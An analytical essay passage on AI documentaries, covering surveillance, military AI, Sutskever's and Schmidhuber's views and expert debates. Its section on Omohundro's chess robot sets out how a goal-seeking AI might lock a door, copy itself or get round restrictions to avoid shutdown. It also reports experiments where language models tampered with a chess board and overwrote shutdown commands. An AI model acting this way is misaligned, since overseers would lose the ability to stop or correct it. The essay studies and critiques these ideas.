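Paine's modest aims answer part of the criticism. He told The Pitt News that he wanted to get people "interested and aware of what's going on" so that everyone could have a say in where the technology went. He wanted to stop a few people at Google and Facebook, the US National Security Agency and China from being in charge of it all, but he didn't want people to give up their computers. He told critics who wanted solutions that filmmakers don't have all the answers and that audiences can do some of the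 work.

Breadth is reasonable in a film for beginners, but this one should still have challenged Musk's claim that DeepMind's AI had administrator-level access to Google's servers, because beginners are the least able to spot the mistake. Even MaryAnn Johanson, who has long been interested in such subjects, repeated the claim as fact.

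## AI in the hands of states and companies: iHuman (2019)

The Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei made *Drone* (2014), a film about the CIA's secret drone war, before turning to AI. According to Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*, she then spent five years among AI developers in the United States, Europe and China. She came away worried mainly about the people who control AI. In *iHuman – the shape of things to come?*, an interview with Business Doc Europe at the Amsterdam premiere, she said that power over AI lay with "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men".

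Paine had combined the abuse of personal data with the danger of a superintelligence that ignores its makers. Schei includes both, but most of *iHuman* is about the harm machines cause by doing exactly what their owners want. Piroddi, in *iHuman (2019)*, prints the film's dialogue without naming the speakers. Near the end, one of them says that AI is neither good nor evil and will "amplify the desires and goals of whoever controls it". A hospital and a secret police force can buy the same face recognition program, so who uses it matters more than any goals the program might have.

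Another speaker says that developers mostly build AI for "killing, spying, and brainwashing", and Schei told Business Doc Europe that most of the industry's money goes to these uses. Advertising was by far the largest business of Google and Facebook, so the claim is true only if online advertising counts as brainwashing, and most people wouldn't use that word for ordinary advertisements.

### Data and faces

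Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist who also appears in Paine's film, is Schei's main source on personal data. He has studied Facebook likes, credit card records and browsing histories, and each time he found that a program with enough data could predict people's behaviour and reveal intimate traits.

The film also includes a forecast that each person will generate 62 gigabytes of data a day by 2025. The figure probably comes from the research firm IDC, which expected the world to create and copy 175 trillion gigabytes that year, or about 62 gigabytes a day for each of 7.7 billion people. But IDC's total includes streamed films, backup copies and readings from factory sensors, so most of it reveals nothing about anyone's character.

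In his most disputed work, Kosinski and Yilun Wang ran photographs from a dating site through ordinary face recognition software, which turned each face into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple statistical model to find which numbers were more common among gay people. Shown one gay man and one straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. Kosinski calls this "terrible news" for gay people around the world, and adds that the same method could find atheists or members of the opposition.

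Picking the gay man from a pair is much easier than finding the gay men in a large group. Suppose a program correctly labels 81 per cent of gay men and 81 per cent of straight men. In a town of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would find about 40 of the gay men and wrongly label about 180 straight men as gay. The program could be dangerous despite these errors, because a government that punishes homosexuality might not care about the 180.

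Kosinski also says in the film that straight men have slightly broader jaws. Critics of the study, including the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, pointed out that straight men more often photograph themselves from below, which makes the jaw look bigger. The model may have learned how people pose and groom themselves for a dating site. This matters in practice because passport offices set rules for the pose, and street cameras film people who aren't posing.

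Other critics compare the work to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Kosinski answers that past bad arguments for a claim don't make it false. He is right about the logic, but he still has to show that the information comes from the face itself and not from the photograph.

He admits that his warnings may give some people ideas. He also wonders whether a program could predict that someone will commit a crime, and compares this with a school psychologist who looks for children with behavioural problems. The psychologist is there to help the child, but another speaker says the police would probably use such a prediction to watch the child more closely and pounce at the first sign of trouble.

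Kosinski concludes that privacy is gone and that societies should prepare for life without it. This doesn't follow from his research. Hospitals hold intimate facts about nearly everyone, which stay mostly private because the law punishes people who leak them. The European Union has since banned systems that use people's faces to infer their sexual orientation or political opinions.

### The feedback loop in policing

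One interviewee explains why predictive policing can entrench bias. American police stop black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so the arrest records are biased. A program trained on those records sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which are then added to the records.

How bad this gets depends on how the program assigns patrols. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but past patrols have produced 60 per cent of recorded arrests in one and 40 per cent in the other.

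| Rule for assigning patrols | The first district's share of arrests in later years |
|---|---|
| In proportion to past arrests | Stays at 60% |
| All to the district with more arrests | Rises to 100% |

The first rule preserves the error forever, and the second makes the other district's crime disappear from the records. The loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims report regardless of where officers are.

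### Google and the Pentagon

Schei spends more time on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, than on any other military use of AI. A drone sensor could film an entire city, but three teams of seven analysts could examine only 15 per cent of the video. At that rate, the military would have needed about 140 analysts to watch all of it. The Pentagon hired Google to build software to find targets in the footage.

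Google told its employees that the work was worth at most $9 million. A reporter says in the film that internal emails showed the company expected as much as $250 million and a certification that would let it bid for far larger contracts. Some employees resigned and others signed a petition. The film also covers Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. The researcher Jack Poulson reads from his letter resigning over it. He recalls that when he raised his concerns, his colleagues were worried but said they didn't know anything. One explanation in the film is that somebody else has divided up the work on a very large project, so each person sees only a small piece.

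These protests had more effect than the film's gloomy mood suggests. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract, and a Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended Dragonfly. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise, made after the Maven protest, not to build AI for weapons.

The film spends less time on other connections between the state and the industry. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, invested early in Palantir, which organises data for police and immigration authorities. The computer graphics researcher Hao Li, whose methods can make people in videos appear to say things they never said, says government and military intelligence agencies fund a lot of his group's research.

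### China

The scenes about Xinjiang are the film's strongest evidence of what a state can do with this technology. A human rights researcher describes a region full of cameras and checkpoints, with QR codes outside people's homes. A program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines the data and produces lists of people for political re-education. The researcher says 13 million Turkic Muslims live under this system.

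The account of China's social credit system is less reliable. A speaker describes a single package of information used to rate each citizen's trustworthiness and determine who gets state services. No such nationwide score existed in 2019. The government had several blacklists, including one that barred people who ignored court judgments from buying plane tickets, and some cities ran their own scoring schemes.

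The film also exaggerates China's plan for AI. A speaker says that China wants to surpass the United States by 2025 and has backed the plan with at least $150 billion in investment. The government's 2017 plan called for major breakthroughs by 2025 and world leadership by 2030. The $150 billion appears to be its target for the core AI industry's annual output in 2030, not an investment budget. Errors like this matter because fear of the other side's spending keeps an arms race going. Kempler left the film convinced that China would beat America.

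### Schmidhuber's stepping stone

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works in Switzerland, is the most cheerful person in the film. IDFA's catalogue calls him "the father of AI", a title many of his colleagues would dispute. The 2018 Turing Award for deep learning went to three other people. Schmidhuber helped invent long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that can retain information from earlier in a sequence. A program needs this to understand speech, since the meaning of a word often depends on one spoken several seconds before. Schmidhuber says the method was running on about three billion phones.

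Schmidhuber sees such products as by-products of his boyhood goal, which was to build something smarter than himself that could solve the problems he couldn't, so that he could retire. He says nearly the same thing in a TEDx talk, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, where he traces the project back to his 1987 thesis.

Schmidhuber calls his method artificial curiosity. In his theory, a program predicts what will happen next and receives a reward whenever its predictions improve. It gets no reward from a blank wall, which it can already predict, or from television static, which it can never learn to predict. It therefore looks for things it can still learn, much as a baby finds out about gravity by dropping toys. Schmidhuber insists that an AI must invent its own tasks to become very smart. This makes the AI harder to control because, as he concedes, its behaviour becomes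 hard to predict.

He accepts this because he thinks humans are only "a little stepping stone" in the universe's evolution towards higher complexity. He expects AI to spread through space, where people can't follow, and finds "beauty and awe" in being part of that. His view resembles that of the Cosmists in de Garis's book, except that it doesn't involve a war. But even if the universe is becoming more complex, that doesn't mean more complexity is better, or that one scientist's awe makes up for what other people might lose.

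Asked whether he feels responsible, Schmidhuber says "Not really" and compares himself to Einstein's parents, who couldn't have known how their son would change the world. The comparison is weak because Einstein's parents didn't set out to produce a physicist, whereas Schmidhuber has been trying to build a superior intelligence since his youth and tells Schei what he expects it to do.

He also thinks regulation is impossible, because scientists are too curious and every military fears falling behind the others. He compares AI to fire, which people kept using because its advantages outweighed its dangers. But people regulate fire heavily. Cities have building codes and fire brigades, and arson is a crime.

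Ny Tid, a Norwegian newspaper whose review is available in machine translation, says Schei should have challenged the experts who claim that nobody can stop AI, because that belief could be self-fulfilling. She may not have wanted to, since she told Business Doc Europe that she didn't consider them delusional and expected AI to equal or surpass humans very soon.

### Sutskever's highway

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, shares Schmidhuber's confidence that AGI is coming but worries far more about how people will build it. He expects AGI to have its own goals, and says OpenAI wants to lead the research so that it can steer those goals from the start. He thinks that if the first AGIs are not programmed correctly, natural selection will favour the ones that put their own survival first.

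Sutskever's prediction needs an extra assumption. Selection favours whatever helps a system get copied, and as long as people do the copying, that may be obedience. Dogs, for example, became common by being useful and friendly to humans. The prediction is much more plausible if the systems can copy themselves, or if developers are too rushed to check what they are copying.

Sutskever then compares future AGIs with people who build a highway. We love animals, he says, but "we are not asking the animals for permission". Musk makes a similar comparison with an anthill in Paine's film, but in Sutskever's version the builders are fond of the animals. An AI could likewise be fond of people and still take their land. To prevent this, its makers would have to build an AI that gives people a say, which is harder than building one that likes them.

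Sutskever thinks competition makes all this worse because racing teams have less time for safety, and he would like several countries to build AGI together. OpenAI was also racing. Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but OpenAI would have decided whether the rival was careful enough.

Sutskever expects the first AGI to run in enormous data centres that use as much energy as ten million homes. For American homes, that would be around 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors. This also undermines Schmidhuber's case against regulation, because a curious scientist couldn't hide anything that large in a laboratory, and inspectors could find it in a satellite photograph.

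### Rule through AI and rule by AI

Sutskever's best-known sentence in the film is "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships." Piroddi's transcript includes the sentence, Ny Tid attributes it to him, and it appears again in a later Guardian film of interviews with him. He doesn't explain it, and it could describe two different things.

| | Rule through AI | Rule by AI |
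|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the aims | A person or a party | The AI |
| What the AI must be able to do | Watch people and enforce orders | Also defeat or outwit its makers |
| Nearest example in 2019 | Xinjiang | None |

Sutskever probably meant rule through AI, because he lists dictatorship with fake news, cyberattacks and automated weapons, all ways people use AI against one another. Musk's "immortal dictator" mostly refers to rule by AI. The highway analogy describes neither kind of rule, since people who build a road don't govern the animals but only keep them from getting in the way.

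Rule through AI would be more stable than older tyrannies mainly because it would need fewer people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the state still collapsed. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, the officer in charge of one crossing let the crowd through on his own initiative. A machine controlling the gate would have kept it shut unless someone in authority ordered it to open.

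The film's evidence shows that AI helps a state watch people, but an "infinitely stable" regime would also need machines to enforce its rule. No government had got that far by 2019. Even Xinjiang advertised around 90,000 police and security jobs in a single year while it was installing the cameras, so the technology was adding to officers' work rather than replacing them.

An infinitely stable dictatorship would also have to solve rivalry at the top. A human ruler still ages, and whoever can give orders to an army of obedient machines controls it. A general who wants to overthrow a traditional dictator has to win over many other officers, but stealing the right password might be enough to take over an automated army. A dictator who ruled through AI could therefore be very safe from the public but still quite vulnerable to their own circle. An AI that ruled by itself would not have this weakness,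 so the word "infinitely" suits that case better, although the film has no evidence for it.

The two can also overlap. If officials in Xinjiang detain someone because the program put their name on a list, and can't say why it is there, the program has made part of the decision, though the Communist Party still chose the list's purpose. A ruler who let the program choose the purposes too, because its advice had always been good, might stay in office but no longer govern.

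### The figure that grows

Between interviews, Schei shows a computer-animated figure that represents AI, made by the Norwegian studio Rebel Unit. In Stash's *“iHuman” A.I Awakening Doc Sequences by Rebel Unit*, lead artist Theodor Groeneboom says the studio was commissioned to depict the awakening of a fictional AI character. The animators began with small seeds that grow into complex structures, then added organic shapes and moved towards human forms, while trying not to make the character too human.

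The figure avoids the familiar clips from *The Terminator*, but it still reminded One Room With A View's reviewer of a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*. It also works against Schei's main point, that a small group of people decides what AI is for, because it grows by itself, like a plant or an embryo, with no visible owner, engineer or funder. It fits better with Schmidhuber's talk of evolution and Sutskever's image of AGI development as an avalanche.

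### Reviews

Cath Clarke gave the film three stars out of five in the *Guardian*. She called it an "apocalyptic package" and wrote that Schei's "real coup here is the range and calibre of her interviews", a line quoted on Rotten Tomatoes. Cinephil, the sales agent, uses "apocalyptic package" in its publicity and also credits *Deadline* with calling the film "a political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control". The same words open the film's own press release, reprinted in The Dream Cage's *Documentary* (2020), so they aren't much of an endorsement.

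Other reviews were mixed. Camden Ferrell of disappointment media gave the film 3.5 out of 5, praising the sections on facial recognition but finding that it tried to cover too much and was sometimes superficial. In Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020), Carsten Knox found it gorgeous but sluggish, and wanted real examples instead of theory. That criticism is fair for the scenes about AGI, but the rest of the film does use real examples, including Maven, Dragonfly and Xinjiang. Cinema Bang's reviewer called the film one-sided and thought the closing caption, which reports that Google and Facebook refused to comment, only made this more obvious. Schei can't be blamed for the refusal, but she could have found someone else to defend the companies.

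Meredith Taylor was more enthusiastic, giving the film four stars, and considered Kosinski one of the good guys. She also mistakenly called Sutskever a specialist in psychographics, which is Kosinski's field.

Critics disagreed about whether Schei wants viewers to do anything. One Room With A View's reviewer saw no call to action and found the film "informative but unhelpful", while 500 Days of Film's reviewer saw an urgent call to action and took some hope from the film's closing appeals for regulation. Several people ask for international rules near the end, but nobody explains what the rules would forbid or who would enforce them.

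### The Guardian's short film

On 2 November 2023 the *Guardian* released *Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world*, a short film about Sutskever that reuses Schei's footage. According to the video's description, the interviews are part of *iHuman*. In a longer summary, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, the newspaper dates them to between 2016 and 2019. It also says that Sutskever was developing ChatGPT in those years. This is misleading, because OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and ChatGPT only in November 2022.

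ChatGPT had already made Sutskever's work famous when the short film came out. Fifteen days later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. The dismissal made Sutskever himself famous. People who wanted to know the reason for it looked for his opinions and found him talking in the film about autonomous beings and arms races. One viewer commented that they had come to learn about him after the firing. Schei had shot the footage at least four years earlier, so it couldn't explain the dismissal.

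In *iHuman*, viewers hear the remark about dictatorships and later see Xinjiang. The new short version keeps the remark but leaves out Xinjiang, the Pentagon and Kosinski, so it is again mostly about what the machines might do.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In Schei's film, he is excited about huge computers because neural networks have finally given the industry a reason to build them. By the 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he thought the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, and he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

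## Experts who disagree: We Need to Talk About A.I. (2020)

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Schei left largely unchallenged in *iHuman*, appears again in Leanne Pooley's *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, this time among people who disagree with him. Pooley interviewed her speakers separately and cut their answers together into something like a debate. In Filmelier's synopsis, experts clash over whether "the promise of exponential gain" outweighs the existential risk. Nobody could enjoy the gain after human extinction, so a more useful question is how large a chance of extinction people should accept to get the benefits.

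Spacific's *We Need To Talk About Ai* credits Pooley as both writer and director. Apple's page for the film has a 2017 copyright line, so the project probably began about three years before the release.

### What Pooley covers

Sanzel's review for TBR News Media gives the fullest description of the film. The speakers repeatedly complain that Hollywood has "hijacked" the discussion of AI. At first the scientists mostly agree that films like *The Terminator* misrepresent their work, but they later disagree about how dangerous AI might become. They also discuss whether a machine could be conscious or have rights, and who would control a superintelligence. Many fear that companies would use it out of greed and armies would use it to kill.

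Pooley returns several times to Baby X, a simulated toddler made by Mark Sagar, who had won Academy Awards for his work on animated faces. Baby X watches people through a camera and learns to connect words with what it sees. Sanzel found it "both fascinating and chilling" and thought it almost human. But Sagar is best at making faces, and a face can look human whether or not the program behind it learns much. The chatbot ELIZA affected people strongly using only typed text.

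Another part of the film covers self-driving cars and the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whom to save. Sanzel reports the idea that a machine would have to be conscious to make such a choice. That is wrong, because a car can follow a rule such as "brake hard and stay in your lane" without being conscious. Whether it deserves blame for the result is a different question. Rodney Brooks, one of the speakers, doubts that the problem will matter on real roads. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects no accident before 2050 in which a car uses a built-in solution to it.

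### Who is on which side

Cinema Clock's cast list names 21 interviewees, and the New Zealand Film Commission adds the director James Cameron. The film runs 86 minutes, so each has less than four minutes on average.

The reviews don't attribute the arguments to individual speakers. Greg Wheeler, writing for The Review Geek, describes some scientists dismissing the danger as science fiction and others warning against that attitude, but he names none of them. But most of the speakers had stated their opinions publicly elsewhere, and they probably told Pooley much the same.

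| Speaker | Background | Side | Opinion outside the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Computer scientist | Alarm | Almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to resist people |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist, MIT | Alarm | Superintelligence could be wonderful or fatal, so safety research can't wait |
| Sam Harris | Neuroscientist and philosopher | Alarm | People are much too relaxed about losing control |
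| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, Berkeley | Alarm | A machine that pursues a fixed goal is dangerous |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist, Louisville | Alarm | People may never be able to control a superintelligence |
| Louis Rosenberg | Head of the company Unanimous A.I. | Alarm | A superintelligence would be like an alien rival, so people should pool their intelligence |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist, formerly MIT | Calm | People overrate how far and how fast AI will go |
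| Oren Etzioni | Then head of the Allen Institute for AI | Calm | Governments should regulate uses of AI, not research |
| Michael Littman | Computer scientist, Brown | Calm | A machine uprising is unrealistic |
| Grady Booch | Software engineer, IBM | Calm | People will teach AI their values |
| Mary Cummings | Engineer, Duke | Neither | People trust machines that aren't reliable enough |
| David Chalmers | Philosopher, New York University | Neither | The singularity deserves serious study, and machines could be conscious |

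Sagar and Cameron are harder to place. Sagar wants to make machines that people can relate to. Cameron co-wrote and directed *The Terminator*, but its screenplay isn't a forecast. Littman (2015) had written that scientists should "leave the robot uprisings to Hollywood screenwriters", and Cameron, whom Pooley interviewed, is one.

Cummings worries about machines that aren't intelligent enough, which is a separate problem from superintelligence. If a car's software mistakes a lorry for the sky, the passengers die whether or not superintelligence eventually arrives.

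### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro makes the most general argument on the alarmed side. It takes longer to explain than the time he must have had in the film, but he set it out in a talk at a 2008 conference in Memphis. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, then asks what a robot would do if its only goal were to play chess.

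Suppose the robot plays 100 games a day and wins half of them. Its goal is to win as many as possible over the next year, but it learns that a technician will switch it off tonight.

| Plan | Chance of success | Wins per day if it succeeds | Expected wins in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the technician switch it off | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the laboratory door | 20% | 50 | 3,650 |
| Copy itself to one other computer | 60% | 50 | 10,950 |
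| Copy itself to ten other computers | 60% | 500 | 109,500 |

The robot can act to avoid being switched off without feeling fear, because it ranks the plans by the last column and being switched off comes last. The same calculation leads it to take resources, because ten computers play more chess than one and its goal doesn't depend on who owns them. Because a draughts player wins no games of chess, the robot would also resist a technician who wanted to turn it into one, leaving people unable to stop or correct it.

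Omohundro doubts that simple restrictions would help, because a clever enough system would look for ways round them. If its makers forbade it to change its own code, it might write a second program to do the forbidden work. Rewarding it for obeying is no easier. If letting itself be switched off counts as 20,000 wins, the robot prefers that to making one copy but not to making ten. If the makers raise the reward to 200,000, it will want to be switched off, and it may misbehave until somebody switches it off.

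A common reply, made in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, is that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. That may be true, but the argument about the chess robot doesn't depend on an instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, notes that the same reasoning applies to companies and committees. He also admits exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, and says he has seen no evidence that giving AI good goals is extremely hard.

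Omohundro's argument is weakest where it moves from having a goal to pursuing it by any available means. An ordinary chess program only compares moves on the board, so it would not consider locking the laboratory door. Omohundro thinks self-improvement would turn such systems into more general planners. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who would therefore drive in circles forever. He argues that a system that examined itself would remove contradictions like this until it behaved like the rational agent of economics, which always maximises some score. But the score could be for playing the best move when asked and then stopping, so a consistent system need not have an open-ended goal. Omohundro still has to explain why engineers would build systems with open-ended goals, or why training would produce them by accident.

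Experiments on language models now give his argument some support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two that resemble the chess robot fairly closely. In one, AI agents playing a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when researchers had told them they couldn't win normally. In the other, models working through maths problems were told to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

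It is less clear why the models did this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. In one study of 16 models, the model could keep pursuing its goal only through a harmful act, so the models may have just been solving the problem in front of them. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) accepts the findings but attributes them to goals, tools and awareness of the situation rather than a survival instinct. Omohundro thinks the robot is dangerous precisely because it solves the problem in front of it. The more important gap is that the studies covered sudden crises and did not test whether a model would quietly gather resources over months.

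### Brooks's case for calm

Brooks ran MIT's largest computer science laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2017 he argued against alarm in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He believed AGI was possible in principle but much further off than most commentators thought.

Brooks (2017) argued that people overrate AI because they judge it as they would judge a person. Someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. An image labelling program of the time could produce the caption but had neither piece of knowledge. Words such as "learn" and "understand" made the mistake worse, because they suggested that the machine did everything a person does when learning or understanding.

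People also expect progress to continue at the same rate. The music storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once customers could carry all their music, they stopped paying for more storage. Kurzweil's point about new technologies taking over from old ones doesn't show that the doubling would have continued, because demand had run out.

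Even a finished technology spreads slowly. Brooks regularly saw factories still using Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because their owners had no reason to replace something that worked. He called the idea of an AI seizing the world's resources to make paper clips a "nutty fantasy", partly because people would be rewiring the factories by hand for decades.

He also argued that an AI clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing trouble for people. That doesn't settle whether it would care, as with the hedge fund in *Lo and Behold*. He further argued that people would have time to adapt before an evil superintelligence appeared, because merely annoying machines would come first, followed by "really grumpy machines".

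This is more reassuring the longer the interval is. If grumpy machines come ten years before dangerous ones, engineers can learn a lot from them, but six months would hardly be enough to agree on what had gone wrong. The weaker machines might also behave well only because they couldn't get away with misbehaving, in which case engineers would get no warning.

Several of Brooks's examples no longer hold. Chatbots now answer all his Frisbee questions easily. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but language models surpassed that level years ago. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) points out that he correctly expected the next big thing in AI no earlier than 2023, but concedes he had no idea it would be language models.

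His view of robots has held up much better. He predicted in 2018 that no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In July 2026 he still knew of no reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks.

Brooks has kept his general position. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies reshape the world economy only after more than 50 years of use. When a reader suggested that AI might be faster, he called this the "this time is different mistake". Most past cases support him, but ChatGPT was evidently an exception, with an estimated 100 million users within about two months.

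Brooks's and Omohundro's views are largely compatible. Omohundro describes what a capable goal-seeking machine would do, and Brooks mostly argues that nobody will build one soon. If the first such machine appeared in 2100, they could both be right. They do disagree about deployment. Old factory equipment would slow down an AI that needed new factories, but Omohundro's chess robot needs only computers that already exist, and Brooks himself says that copying software costs nothing. Brooks's complaint that people treat future AI as magic is stronger, because Omohundro says there are "a million ways to get around constraints" without showing that any particular machine could find one.

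### Does equal time inform viewers?

When nearly all experts agree, giving each side one speaker misleads people. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this with economists' opinions in experiments published in 2016. All participants saw how many economists held each view, but those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling near-agreement from real division.

Nobody could have given Pooley such a clear count for AI. Etzioni had tried to get one in 2016 by asking fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. He took this as evidence that experts weren't worried. Russell and Allan Dafoe rightly replied that he had asked about the date and not the danger, and that a person can worry about something 30 years away. Etzioni and Russell, who had already had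 this dispute in print, both appear in Pooley's film.

In a larger survey in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers directly about the danger and received 352 responses. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. A 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents produced the same median.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent agrees with neither "it will kill us" nor "it's science fiction". A director who cuts between those extremes can hide the most typical opinion. Giving both sides equal time probably makes extinction seem likelier than most researchers thought it was. Dropping the alarmed speakers would mislead viewers more, because a 5 per cent risk is far higher than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

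The table of speakers lists six alarmed speakers and four calm ones, so Pooley's cast wasn't evenly balanced either. Whether the speakers answer one another matters more. Someone interviewed alone can't reply to another speaker's argument unless the director puts it to them. Wheeler thought the film was at its best when the experts "duel it out in separate interviews", but interviews like these show only that they disagree. To learn why, viewers would need to hear Brooks asked about the chess robot and Omohundro asked about the factories.

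Six years later, the same complaint was made about *The A.I. Doc*. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objected that the filmmakers gave equal credence to both sides even though the heads of AI companies had a huge financial interest in reassuring people. It also noted that speaking order matters when nobody challenges the speakers. The financial conflict of interest is less serious in Pooley's film because her best-known optimists were mostly academics and engineers. Rosenberg, however, was selling a technology for pooling human intelligence, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy he proposed.

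### HAL and the other film machines

Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut Dave Bowman in *2001*, narrates the film and occasionally appears on screen, walking through crowded streets. Pooley uses HAL 9000, the computer that refuses to let Bowman back into the spaceship, as her main example of a machine that stops obeying. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) explains that HAL shocked audiences in 1968 because earlier films had made malevolent robots strong rather than clever.

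Wheeler gave the film 6.5 out of 10. His main complaint was Dullea's narration, which he found almost a parody. Dullea mentions *2001* so often that Wheeler sometimes felt he was watching an advertisement for it. He also thought the film relied heavily on Fox News clips, which added to the fear-mongering, although reports from other countries partly made up for this. A news presenter's alarm isn't evidence that the danger is real. Sanzel was kinder and heard "dry menace" in Dullea's voice, but he also called the film "occasionally alarmist" and found a quick montage of demagogues unsubtle.

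Catriona Campbell, a specialist in human-computer interaction quoted by NZ On Screen, disagreed. She thought the mixture of interviews, graphics, film scenes and news created urgency "without going totally doomster on us".

Pooley seems to have used more science fiction than the other five directors. Her clips span nearly a century, by Sanzel's count, and include a scene from the 1927 silent film *Metropolis* that she pairs with sex robots. Paine also used *The Terminator* and *2001*, while Herzog filmed a statue of a television robot and then made fun of the idea. Schei commissioned her own animated figure. It is unclear whether Ptolemy or Schanze used any such clips.

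The clips can lead viewers to pick a side in the debate before the experts speak. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligence, complains that such debates become a "referendum" on how people feel about the word "AI". Someone who thinks of killer robots will think Omohundro is a crank, while someone who thinks of a vacuum cleaner will see nothing to discuss.

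Even so, the speakers who say Hollywood has misled everyone are a little unfair to it. HAL turns on the crew after learning that they may disconnect it, and it tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. In Cameron's *Terminator 2*, the defence computer Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down. Both machines have roughly the same motive as the chess robot, but the films add emotion. Scalar's *2001* describes HAL pleading for its life as Bowman shuts it down, and HAL says it is afraid. The chess robot would make the same plea if doing so raised its expected number of wins.

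## Who was interviewed and who was not

Across the six films, 118 named people make 132 appearances, because ten of them appear in more than one film. Pooley's film shares four speakers with Schei's and three with Paine's.

A person counts here if a cast list credits them as themselves, or if a festival, funder or reviewer names them as taking part. Directors, narrators and people seen only in archive footage don't count. Anyone with several jobs is listed under their main one, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. Hao Li, for example, taught at a university but also ran Pinscreen, the company in his credit.

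| Film | Academic researchers | Company founders and executives | Journalists and authors | Entertainers, officials and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* (20) | Hugo de Garis, Neil Gershenfeld, William Hurlbut, Kevin Warwick | Peter Diamandis, Ben Goertzel, Dean Kamen, Aaron Kleiner, Ray Kurzweil, Robert Metcalfe, Philip Rosedale | Tom Abate, Kevin Kelly | William Shatner (actor), Stevie Wonder (musician), Colin Powell (former US secretary of state), Hannah Kurzweil (mother), Sonya Kurzweil (wife), Steve Rabinowitz (college friend), Chuck Missler (Bible teacher) |
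| *Plug and Pray* (12) | Minoru Asada, Neil Gershenfeld, Michael Himmelsbach, Hiroshi Ishiguro, Kaoru Kurumizawa, Michael Manz, Giorgio Metta, Joel Moses, Masahiro Shiomi, Joseph Weizenbaum, Hans-Joachim Wünsche | Ray Kurzweil | None | None |
| *Lo and Behold* (29) | Joydeep Biswas, Marcel Just, Bob Kahn, Leonard Kleinrock, Lawrence Krauss, Felix James Lockman, Tom Mitchell, Raj Rajkumar, Adrien Treuille, J. Michael Vandeweghe, Lucianne Walkowicz, Jonathan Zittrain | Sam Curry, Danny Hillis, Kevin Mitnick, Elon Musk, Sebastian Thrun | Ted Nelson | Christina, Christos, Danielle, Kira and Lesli Catsouras (bereaved family), Diane Schou and Jennifer Wood (residents of Green Bank), Tom and Chloe (in treatment for internet addiction), Hilarie Cash (therapist), Shawn Carpenter (security analyst) |
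| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (26) | Hiroshi Ishiguro, Jerry Kaplan, Michal Kosinski, Hod Lipson, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | Rana el Kaliouby, David Ferrucci, Sean Gourley, Eric Horvitz, Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk, Andrew Ng, D. Scott Phoenix, Sebastian Thrun, Justin Wisz, Shivon Zilis | James Barrat, Hannes Grassegger, John Markoff, Peter Singer, Tim Urban | Jonathan Nolan (television writer), Christine Fox (former US defence official), Brian Herman and Enrique Jacome (doctors) |
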